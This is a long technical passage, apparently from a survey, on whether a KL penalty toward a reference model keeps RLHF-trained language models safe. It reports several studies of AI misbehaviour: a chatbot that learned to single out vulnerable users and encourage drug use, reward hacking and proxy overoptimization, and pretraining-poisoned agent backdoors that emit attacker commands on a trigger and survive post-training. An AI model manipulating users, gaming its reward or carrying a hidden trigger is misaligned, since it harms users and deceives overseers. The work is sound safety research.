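His experiments also gave mixed results. He trained quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations in three control tasks, and in all three they beat agents trained to maximize the proxy. They did clearly better than plain imitation only in the hopping-robot task, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. In a pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. But the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these were neural networks that approximated one.

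If the proxy reward lies between 0 and R, the optimum under a KL penalty also has a likelihood-ratio cap: no response becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) studies the class of policies that satisfy a bound of this form. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is about 22,000. Lowering it to 10 requires a β of at least 0.43. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that sometimes observe false rewards. It bounds the reward that a quantilizing agent loses, and the bound is small when few states are corrupt. Soft-max policies, which choose in proportion to an exponential of reward, have no comparable bound, and the KL-penalized optimum is a soft-max policy when the reference is uniform.

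Quantilizing a language model doesn't require new training. Comments on *explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggest drawing many responses from a trusted model, estimating the score that marks the top few percent, and rejecting everything below it. Taking the best of n samples has a similar effect, since a response can't be chosen unless it is drawn, which makes it at most n times as likely as under the trusted model. This cap on the increase in probability has to cover the whole course of action, because a cap of 10 on each of six separate decisions allows a factor of a million overall. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

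### What averages over prompts and tokens hide

The KL penalty in training is an average over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats can mean no change on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on the other 1%. On that 1%, a response that the reference gives once in a million times could appear 76% of the time. Across all prompts it would appear 0.76% of the time, which is within the overall limit of 1.2%, but that limit does little to protect a group of people if all the affected prompts come from them.

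Training can produce policies that concentrate harm in this way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described personal problems to a therapy chatbot, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. The model learned to recognize those users from clues about their character and encouraged harmful behavior in them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

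Williams and colleagues did not test a limit on KL divergence, and they simulated users with other language models. But such a limit would not necessarily prevent this behavior. A limit of 0.1 nats on the average allows 5 nats for 2% of users if the divergence is zero for the rest, and 5 nats can raise the probability of a response from one in a million to 41%.

An average can also hide severe harm. A model that usually gives slightly better advice than the reference model, but occasionally gives catastrophic advice, may still do less harm on average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of harm with the reference's. Its criterion, first-order stochastic dominance, requires that the new model be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm.

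A small KL divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves in a lemma that the divergence over a whole response equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A model that averages 0.01 nats per token therefore reaches 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues tested how much a model can change its behavior under a fixed limit on total KL divergence. A language model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The researchers capped the policy's divergence from the reference, the base version of Mixtral, at 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5, which was better than risking a negative one. The first few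 silent turns used much of the 20 nats. By then silence was the pattern of the conversation, and the reference would probably have continued it too, so further silence added little divergence.

Twenty nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.08 nats per token. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total, the divergence per token fell, but the teacher was silent just as often under the 10-nat limit and more often under the 20-nat limit. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and preferred the reference's teaching to that of the trained models in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

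### What the penalty does prevent

If the reference gives an event zero probability, any model at a finite KL divergence from it must also give that event zero probability. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. A limit of 0.01 on total variation would let a new model give 1% probability to something that the reference never does. They also prove that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest possible proxy value gain probability. If maximizing the proxy is dangerous, these are the worst actions to make more likely, and they become more likely even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

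Language models assign zero probability to almost nothing, so strict impossibility matters less than how much KL divergence it takes to make a very improbable event likely. The less probable the event is under the reference model, the more divergence this requires. Raising an event's probability to 1% takes 0.08 nats if its reference probability is one in a million, and about 2.2 nats if it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A particular long response can easily be that improbable, but a harmful event usually includes a vast number of differently worded responses, and their combined probability determines the divergence required.

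The bounds describe the worst policy at a given distance, which training may not produce. In *RL's Razor* (2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, determined how much earlier knowledge and ability a fine-tuned model lost. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it favored solutions with a small divergence. This is good evidence that staying close to the original model preserves ordinary abilities, but weaker evidence about rare harms, which hardly affect scores on ordinary tasks.

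Moving away from the reference model can also be beneficial. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training at several KL penalty weights, followed by fine-tuning on other tasks. Up to a threshold, models that moved further from the reference during safety training remained safer after the later fine-tuning. A tight limit on divergence would have kept them closer to a less safe starting point.

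### When a proxy gain becomes a true loss

The bounds so far leave open whether training makes a model better or worse overall. Define the reward error of a response as its proxy reward minus its true reward, measured on the same scale. Then for any policy,

$$\text{true gain}=\text{proxy gain}-\text{growth in reward error},$$

where each term is the new model's expected value minus the reference's. A constant added to every proxy reward cancels out, so the arbitrary zero point of the reward model doesn't matter. The new model is worse than the reference exactly when the growth in reward error exceeds the proxy gain. This is also how Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking: a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same definition.

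The penalty affects only the proxy gain directly. At the exact optimum, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is r(y)/β − log Z. Averaging this over the new model's responses gives the KL divergence from the reference, and averaging it over the reference's responses gives minus the divergence in the opposite direction. Subtracting one from the other removes log Z and leaves

$$\text{proxy gain}=\beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

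The proxy gain thus exceeds its guaranteed minimum, β times the divergence, by β times the divergence in the opposite direction. The three-response example, in which the reward model overrates a confident but dangerous answer, illustrates both relations. The reward error is 5 for that answer and zero for the other two.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β × KL divergence | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
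| Proxy gain | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.74 |
| Growth in reward error | 0.04 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| True gain | 0.03 | −0.10 | −2.26 |

Each true gain is the proxy gain minus the increase in expected error, apart from rounding. At β = 0.5, the dangerous answer's probability rises by 6.2 percentage points, which adds 0.31 to the expected error and more than cancels the proxy gain of 0.21. This happens even though the proxy correlates fairly well with true reward, at 0.79 over the reference model's responses.

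Errors that are independent of true quality under the reference would not cause a loss, because exp(r/β) then splits into a factor for true quality and a factor for error, and the first can only raise expected true reward. (This assumes that Z is finite, which can fail for heavy-tailed errors.) For the optimum to be worse than the reference, large overestimates must occur disproportionately on bad responses, as in the three-response example.

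The inequality can limit divergence in advance, but the limit can be loose. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that if every reward lies between −R and R, the divergence at the optimum is at most 2R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and 13.8 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million response certain. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, use the tighter limit, proxy gain divided by β, to argue that preference training largely preserves a model's stored knowledge. They add that the limit applies to the ideal optimum and a model trained for too long can overshoot it.

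### Similar text with different consequences

Another objection is that the penalty compares what models write, while harm depends on the consequences. An AI agent that manages files might differ from the reference by one word in one command, and that word might make the command delete a backup.

Laidlaw and colleagues develop this objection for tasks with many steps. They distinguish a policy's distribution of actions in each situation from its occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions it encounters over time. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing policies by either distribution is equivalent. Over many steps, small differences in actions can lead to large differences in occupancy measure. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a proxy reward that included the cost of insulin led a policy to give slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions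 stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

They then compared penalties on the two kinds of distance, using the best of several weights for each penalty. The returns below are in thousands for glucose control, where less negative is better. For the chatbot, the returns are in reward-model units, and they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

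| Training | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward with no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 | Same as on actions |

The ordinary penalty prevented a collapse in both tasks and improved the chatbot. In glucose control it did not improve on the reference, while the occupancy penalty improved on it substantially. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a lower limit on the change in true reward. They expect the difference between the two kinds of penalty to matter for language models as developers train them to use tools and hold long conversations.

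The objection is strongest against penalties averaged over steps. If one adds up the divergence over an entire episode, the rare-event bound applies to consequences as well as text, because the outcome depends on the actions and on an environment that is the same for both models. But small divergences at each step can add up to a large total. An agent that diverges by 0.05 nats at each of 200 steps reaches 10 nats, at which a one-in-a-million accident can become 76% likely. The divergence may also come from one early decision. If the reference adopts a plan once in 100 attempts, a new model that always adopts it diverges by 4.6 nats, and carrying out the plan adds no further divergence as long as the new model proceeds as the reference would.

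Even the total KL divergence is usually averaged over the situations that arose in training. Cohen and colleagues use a stricter measure, the highest divergence over every sequence of observations the agent could receive, so a limit on it also holds in environments that training never included. In any environment, though, the bound on harm depends on how likely the reference model is to cause that harm there. A command that deletes files may be disastrous on a company's servers even though it is harmless in a test environment, so a low rate of harm in the reference model's written answers does not show that the rate will be low once it can act.

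## What is known about the safety of a supervised reference model

The first premise of the safety argument is that the reference model is acceptably safe. The reason given is that it learned from responses that people wrote or approved. This is enough only if those people behaved well, the model imitates them on prompts like those in its training data, and it also behaves well on other prompts.

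### What the model learned before the demonstrations

A company that hires 40 contractors to write demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, has a fair amount of control over them because it can screen them and check their work. But their demonstrations are a small part of the reference model's training data. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model pretrained on web text as a convenient starting point for RLHF rather than a principled one, and warns that its biases can persist through training. For example, if the pretrained model tends to sound confident when it is correct, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly, and reinforcement learning makes the policy sound more confident.

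To measure how much the earlier text matters, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in scenarios involving, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%.

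All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included well over 100,000 safety examples. The supervised stage covered about 4 billion tokens, after 550 billion tokens of earlier training. Under an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

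Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems to the training data raised the share of misaligned choices to 51% before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning that model made fewer of them than the one trained on ordinary text. The questions were multiple-choice, so they don't measure how a model would act as an agent.

### What imitation training controls

Even with perfect demonstrators, supervised training controls the wrong divergence for safety. Write τ for the distribution of responses that people would give to a prompt. Training minimizes the average of −log π_ref(y) over people's responses, and this average has two parts:

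$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=H(\tau)+\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

H(τ), the entropy of people's responses, measures how varied those responses are. Training cannot change it, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence from the people to the model. This divergence is an average over people's responses, so it is large when the model gives little probability to a response that people often give. It is barely affected by probability the model gives to responses that people never give. For example, a model that puts 1% of its probability on such responses, and otherwise matches people exactly, has a divergence of −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

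Safety depends on the divergence from the new model to the people, which is an average over what the new model does.

| Divergence | What limits it |
|---|---|
| From people to reference, KL(τ‖π_ref) | Supervised training |
| From new model to reference, KL(π‖π_ref) | The KL penalty |
| From new model to people, KL(π‖τ) | Nothing directly |

Even if the new model is close to the reference in KL divergence and the reference is close to people, the new model can be far from people. With an ordinary distance, the triangle inequality would guarantee that the new model is fairly close to people, but KL divergence does not satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues give a simple proof. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, the reference takes it 1% of the time, and the new model is identical to the reference. The divergence from the new model to the reference is then 0 nats, and the divergence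 from people to the reference is 0.01 nats, but the divergence from the new model to people is infinite.

The reference model's divergence from people is infinite only if people never take the harmful action. If they take it once in a million times, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, even though the reference model takes it 1% of the time, ten thousand times as often. Optimization can then widen the gap. With a limit of 1 nat on its divergence from the reference model, the new model can take the action about 36% of the time, which puts it 4.3 nats from people.

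### Imitating people in situations without precedent

These examples assume that the reference gives some probability to things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator must give such things some probability in new situations. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that no computer can carry out exactly.

1. The imitator starts with every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators choose their actions. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses count for more.
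2. As it observes the demonstrators, it increases the weight of hypotheses that predicted their actions well. Its own prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses.
3. Now take any hypothesis, and any event that has never happened. There is a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then pursues near-maximal reward. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, because it must also describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.
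4. Until the event happens, the original and the variant predict exactly the same actions. No amount of past data can therefore change the ratio of their weights, and the variant keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
5. When the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least 2^−Δ. A new model that switches to this behavior has a likelihood ratio of at most 2^Δ, so its divergence from the imitator is at most Δ log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit, over the whole of its remaining life.

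For example, an imitator might learn from customer-service conversations that all took place before 2030. Those conversations perfectly fit both the hypothesis that staff answer questions and the hypothesis that they answer questions until 2030 and then say nothing. The imitator gives more weight to the first because it is simpler, but it has no evidence against the second.

The bound does not depend on how well the demonstrators behaved, and it hardly depends on the amount of data. More data can help only by including simple events that would otherwise be unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A policy can also copy the imitator exactly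 until such an event occurs, using none of its permitted divergence before then.

The result matters for safety if near-maximal reward is itself dangerous, as it would be if an agent could get it by taking control of its own reward. How much the result matters in practice depends on Δ. For a program of only 125 bytes, or 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats. This is far more than the 6 to 10 nats per response that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves room for such a switch. But the theorem concerns an agent's total divergence over its lifetime, and an agent that may diverge by 10 nats on each of 100 tasks may diverge by 1,000 nats in total, which is more than the bound.

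### The Mixtral teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a real language model, using the base version of Mixtral as the imitator. In their experiment, a simulated teacher learned to say nothing. A KL limit of 10 nats is enough to switch completely to a behavior that the reference shows once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations between real teachers and students has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher's behavior was more than 10 nats from human behavior but stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates people.

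The table gives the full results of the comparisons, as the percentage in which GPT-3.5 favored the first policy named. The margins of error are about two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

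The 10-nat teacher could not make every reply empty within its divergence limit, but it used almost all of that limit to make more of them empty. The 20-nat teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the same number of tokens. Empty replies were no rarer in longer conversations, because more of each conversation came after the switch to empty replies.

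The researchers built a fixed limit into the policy because they could not find a penalty weight that worked. When the weight was low, the reward from a successful strategy outweighed the penalty, and when it was high enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn.

The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The judge was an older language model, and nobody measured the divergence from real teachers. Mixtral isn't an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. It does show that a policy can move an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern with little divergence. A typical RLHF reference might be less vulnerable to this, since the reference in the experiment had no supervised fine-tuning on chosen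 demonstrations.

### References that are too confident

The theorem assumes an imitator that spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations, but a neural network can concentrate its probability there instead. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts in simulated tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each network predicted a normal distribution over actions. Its variance should have grown in situations far from the demonstrations, but it fell to nearly zero.

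A KL penalty then pushes the policy toward predictions that have no basis in the data. For normal distributions, the divergence includes the term d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance between the two policies' average actions and σ is the reference's standard deviation. If σ is ten times too small, this term is a hundred times larger for the same d. In the experiments, this pulled policies toward poor actions and made learning slow and unstable. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, fixed this and gave much better results.

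Language models choose among tokens instead of continuous movements, so the effect may differ in size for them. But the KL penalty uses the reference's probabilities the same way whether or not any data support them. In an unfamiliar situation, a reference that is too uncertain can let the new model behave badly, and one that is too confident can keep the new model close to a bad guess.

### An imitator that asks for help

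Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, a pessimistic imitator based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It ranks the hypotheses about the demonstrators by their current weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above them. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with probability equal to the difference.

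Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, people would answer a question 90% of the time and refuse 10%. Under the other, they would do each half the time. The pessimistic imitator answers 50% of the time, refuses 10% and asks for help the other 40%.

If the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. Since the reference's probability is the denominator in the likelihood ratio, it follows that

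$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{people}).$$

Limiting divergence from this reference therefore also limits divergence from people, a guarantee that supervised training cannot provide. If α is less than δ times the correct hypothesis's initial weight, that hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. In safe policy improvement, by contrast, copying an estimated baseline adds an error term to the guarantee.

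The drawback is that the new model must sometimes ask for help too. If it had to act every time in the example above, its divergence from the imitator would be at least −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats. The need for help declines over time, because the imitator's probabilities of asking, when cubed, have a finite sum over unlimited time.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the hypothesis that matters. They also acknowledge that keeping a system close to human behavior could limit how far it surpasses human abilities.

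### What testing can certify

A developer can test the reference model by sampling its responses. Suppose none of 3,000 sampled responses is harmful. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. More generally, if none of n sampled responses is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

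This limit weakens quickly as training moves the model away from the reference. By the rare-event bound, a new model 1 nat from the reference could produce harmful responses up to about 22% of the time. At 10 nats the bound is 100%, so the test no longer limits the rate of harm. The next table gives the number of clean samples from the reference that would be enough to certify, with 95% confidence, that the new model's rate of harm is at most 1%.

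| Divergence from the reference (nats) | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 18 million |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |

These figures allow for the worst policy at each distance, but they assume that the evaluator recognizes every harmful response and that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts users will send. If the evaluator misses half of the harmful responses, 3,000 clean results can only bound the rate of harmful responses at 0.2%. If users send kinds of prompts the test left out, the results give no upper bound on the rate for those prompts.

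### Measured harm in supervised models

Real reference models give harmful answers well over 0.1% of the time on requests designed to elicit harm. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive training stages of two versions of OLMo 3, an openly documented model with 7 billion parameters. One version answers directly and the other reasons at length first. The table shows the percentage of answers that gave substantive help with harmful requests from two standard collections.

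| Stage | Direct, SORRY-Bench | Direct, AILuminate | Reasoning, SORRY-Bench | Reasoning, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the unsafe behavior, which is good evidence that a supervised model is a much better reference than a pretrained one. After this stage, the direct version was also safer than the finished model, whose unsafe rate on AILuminate was twice as high. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the KL penalty built into its objective, came between the two stages and raised the unsafe rate in both versions. The remaining unsafe behavior also makes the rare-event bound very weak. With a starting unsafe rate of 3.0%, a KL limit of 1 nat allows a rate as high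 as 48%.

Latif and colleagues collected one response per prompt and used another language model to judge it, so small differences in their results mean little. The stages also differ in training data, so it is hard to say what caused each change.

The same weights can also be more or less safe depending on how people use them. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be turned on or off. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, so a safety test in one mode is weak evidence about safety in the other. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the worst case and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest model.

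Good demonstrations don't improve every model equally. *Beyond SFT* (2025) fine-tuned two reasoning models on the same set of safety demonstrations. The safety score of a Granite model rose by only 0.02. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs started with a lower score but improved far more and finished ahead of the Granite model.

Some supervised training makes a model less safe. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after training on various tasks. Supervised fine-tuning made them significantly more harmful, while reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check barely changed how harmful they were. OLMo 3 probably differs because its supervised training data included many safety examples. A developer who adds a supervised stage to teach a skill may therefore end up with a less safe reference model.

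### Faults that ordinary tests miss

A reference model can pass every ordinary test and still have a serious fault. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted such a fault by corrupting 0.1% of the text used to train models from scratch. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that write computer commands. When a request contained a certain kind of ordinary-looking text, the agent could respond with a command that would let an attacker run any program on the user's machine.

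The table shows results for their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| Stage | Harmful command in a single attempt | In at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 48.7% | 92.0% |
| After DPO, β = 0.2 | 48.3% | 91.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.02 | 50.9% | 92.7% |

On a standard set of test prompts, the same models produced the harmful command in 0.0% of samples and matched clean models in ability scores. No realistic number of samples from those prompts would have revealed the fault. Faults of this kind were weaker in smaller models, and a version that responded to a rare string of symbols survived in only 10.5% of cases over 32 attempts.

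Every run included a KL penalty, so the experiment can't show how much of the persistence the penalty caused. The simplest explanation is that the clean training prompts never triggered the fault, so the reward had nothing to correct. Supervised training can reduce such faults. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that training on clean demonstrations cut the rate of an inherited fault from 100% to 20% in one model and to 7% in another. But reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty then left the rates at 20% and 8%.

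### How the penalty resists correction

When training does bring out a fault, the penalty still weighs against correcting it. At the exact optimum, the odds of a good response g against a bad one b are

$$\frac{\pi^*(g)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(g)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big).$$

If the reference model makes a bad response 20 times as likely as a good one, and the good one's reward is 1 higher, then fine-tuning with β = 0.5 improves the good response's relative odds by a factor of 7.4. The bad response is still 2.7 times as likely as the good one, even though the reward model scored both correctly.

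*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the same effect on matters of opinion. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model reproduces this exactly. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 14% of the time if the reference gives it 10% of the time, and 93% of the time if the reference gives it 90% of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that this bias persists even with a perfect reward model, and that replacing KL divergence with other measures from the same family, the f-divergences, does not remove it. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, because the training target is biased.

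In DPO, the effect appears as a training signal that fades too soon. For a pair of responses that people compared, let Δ be the log of how many times likelier the model makes the preferred response than the rejected one, and Δ_ref the same quantity for the reference. The strength of the signal from a pair is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\beta(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)}.$$

At the start of training, Δ equals Δ_ref and the signal is 0.5. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1 and Δ_ref = −3, so the reference makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. When training has raised Δ to −1, the signal has dropped to 0.12, but the model still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely.

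Yuan and colleagues found that a reference that had already had preference training still gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs in a widely used dataset. This figure may overstate how often the reference misranks responses by quality, since a longer response has a lower total probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that the pairs a DPO model ranks correctly after training are mostly those its reference already ranked correctly. Even a mild error in the reference can effectively prevent DPO from learning the right order.

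The penalty is much less of an obstacle when a fault is rare and the reward model detects it. Eliminating a response that the reference gives 3% of the time requires a divergence of only 0.03 nats, and at β = 0.1 a reward 1 unit lower divides its odds by about 22,000. Correcting a common fault requires more divergence. Raising a good response from 5% to 99% takes 2.9 nats, which at β = 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 1.5 units of reward. Training does not correct a fault that the reward model fails to detect, whatever the penalty weight, and it makes the fault more common if the reward model scores the bad response higher.

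## How true quality falls while the KL penalty is in force

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that near the reference, higher proxy reward means higher true reward. For the exact optimum this holds under a mild condition, provided that the policy stays near enough. Write r for proxy reward and v for true reward. As β falls from a very large value, the optimal policy moves away from the reference. Differentiating the formula for that policy gives the rate at which its expected true reward changes:

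$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[v]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(v,r).$$

The covariance is positive when responses with above-average proxy reward tend to have above-average true reward. If this holds for the reference model's responses, a strong enough penalty gives the optimal policy a higher average true reward than the reference. But the covariance on the right-hand side is taken over the new policy's responses, and it can turn negative as the policy moves away from the reference. True reward peaks where this covariance reaches zero, while proxy reward never falls, because its rate of change is its own variance, which can't be negative.

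In the three-response example, where the reward model overrates a dangerous answer about a medicine, true reward peaks at β ≈ 1.1, at a KL divergence of 0.03 nats from the reference. As β decreases further, true reward falls, and it drops below the reference's at β ≈ 0.66, or 0.10 nats. Finding the peak for real reward models requires experiments.

### Gold reward models

The first systematic measurements came from OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Finally,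 they optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases gold reward first rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward over that policy fitted these curves:

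$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, a is the rate of early improvement and b is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. So if the peak is at 10 nats and the curves still hold at higher KL divergences, the policy becomes worse than the reference beyond 40 nats with best-of-n and 74 nats with reinforcement learning.

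Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable because its slope at zero is infinite, which can't be right for very small divergences.

Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave higher gold reward, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

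Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty weight and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. At a given divergence, the penalty raised proxy reward but didn't measurably improve gold reward, so the gap between the two widened. The rise in proxy reward is expected, because the exact optimum of the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence. The penalty made a run settle earlier on the same gold-reward curve, which the researchers compared to stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows drift even without an explicit penalty.

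KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized a policy. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so a limit that works for one method may be wrong for the other.

True reward fell, so the proxies' errors can't have been independent, normally distributed noise. With noise of that kind, true reward would have risen by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy.

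### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Four years later Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reference chooses among them without regard to reward. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no policy can gain more than

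$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

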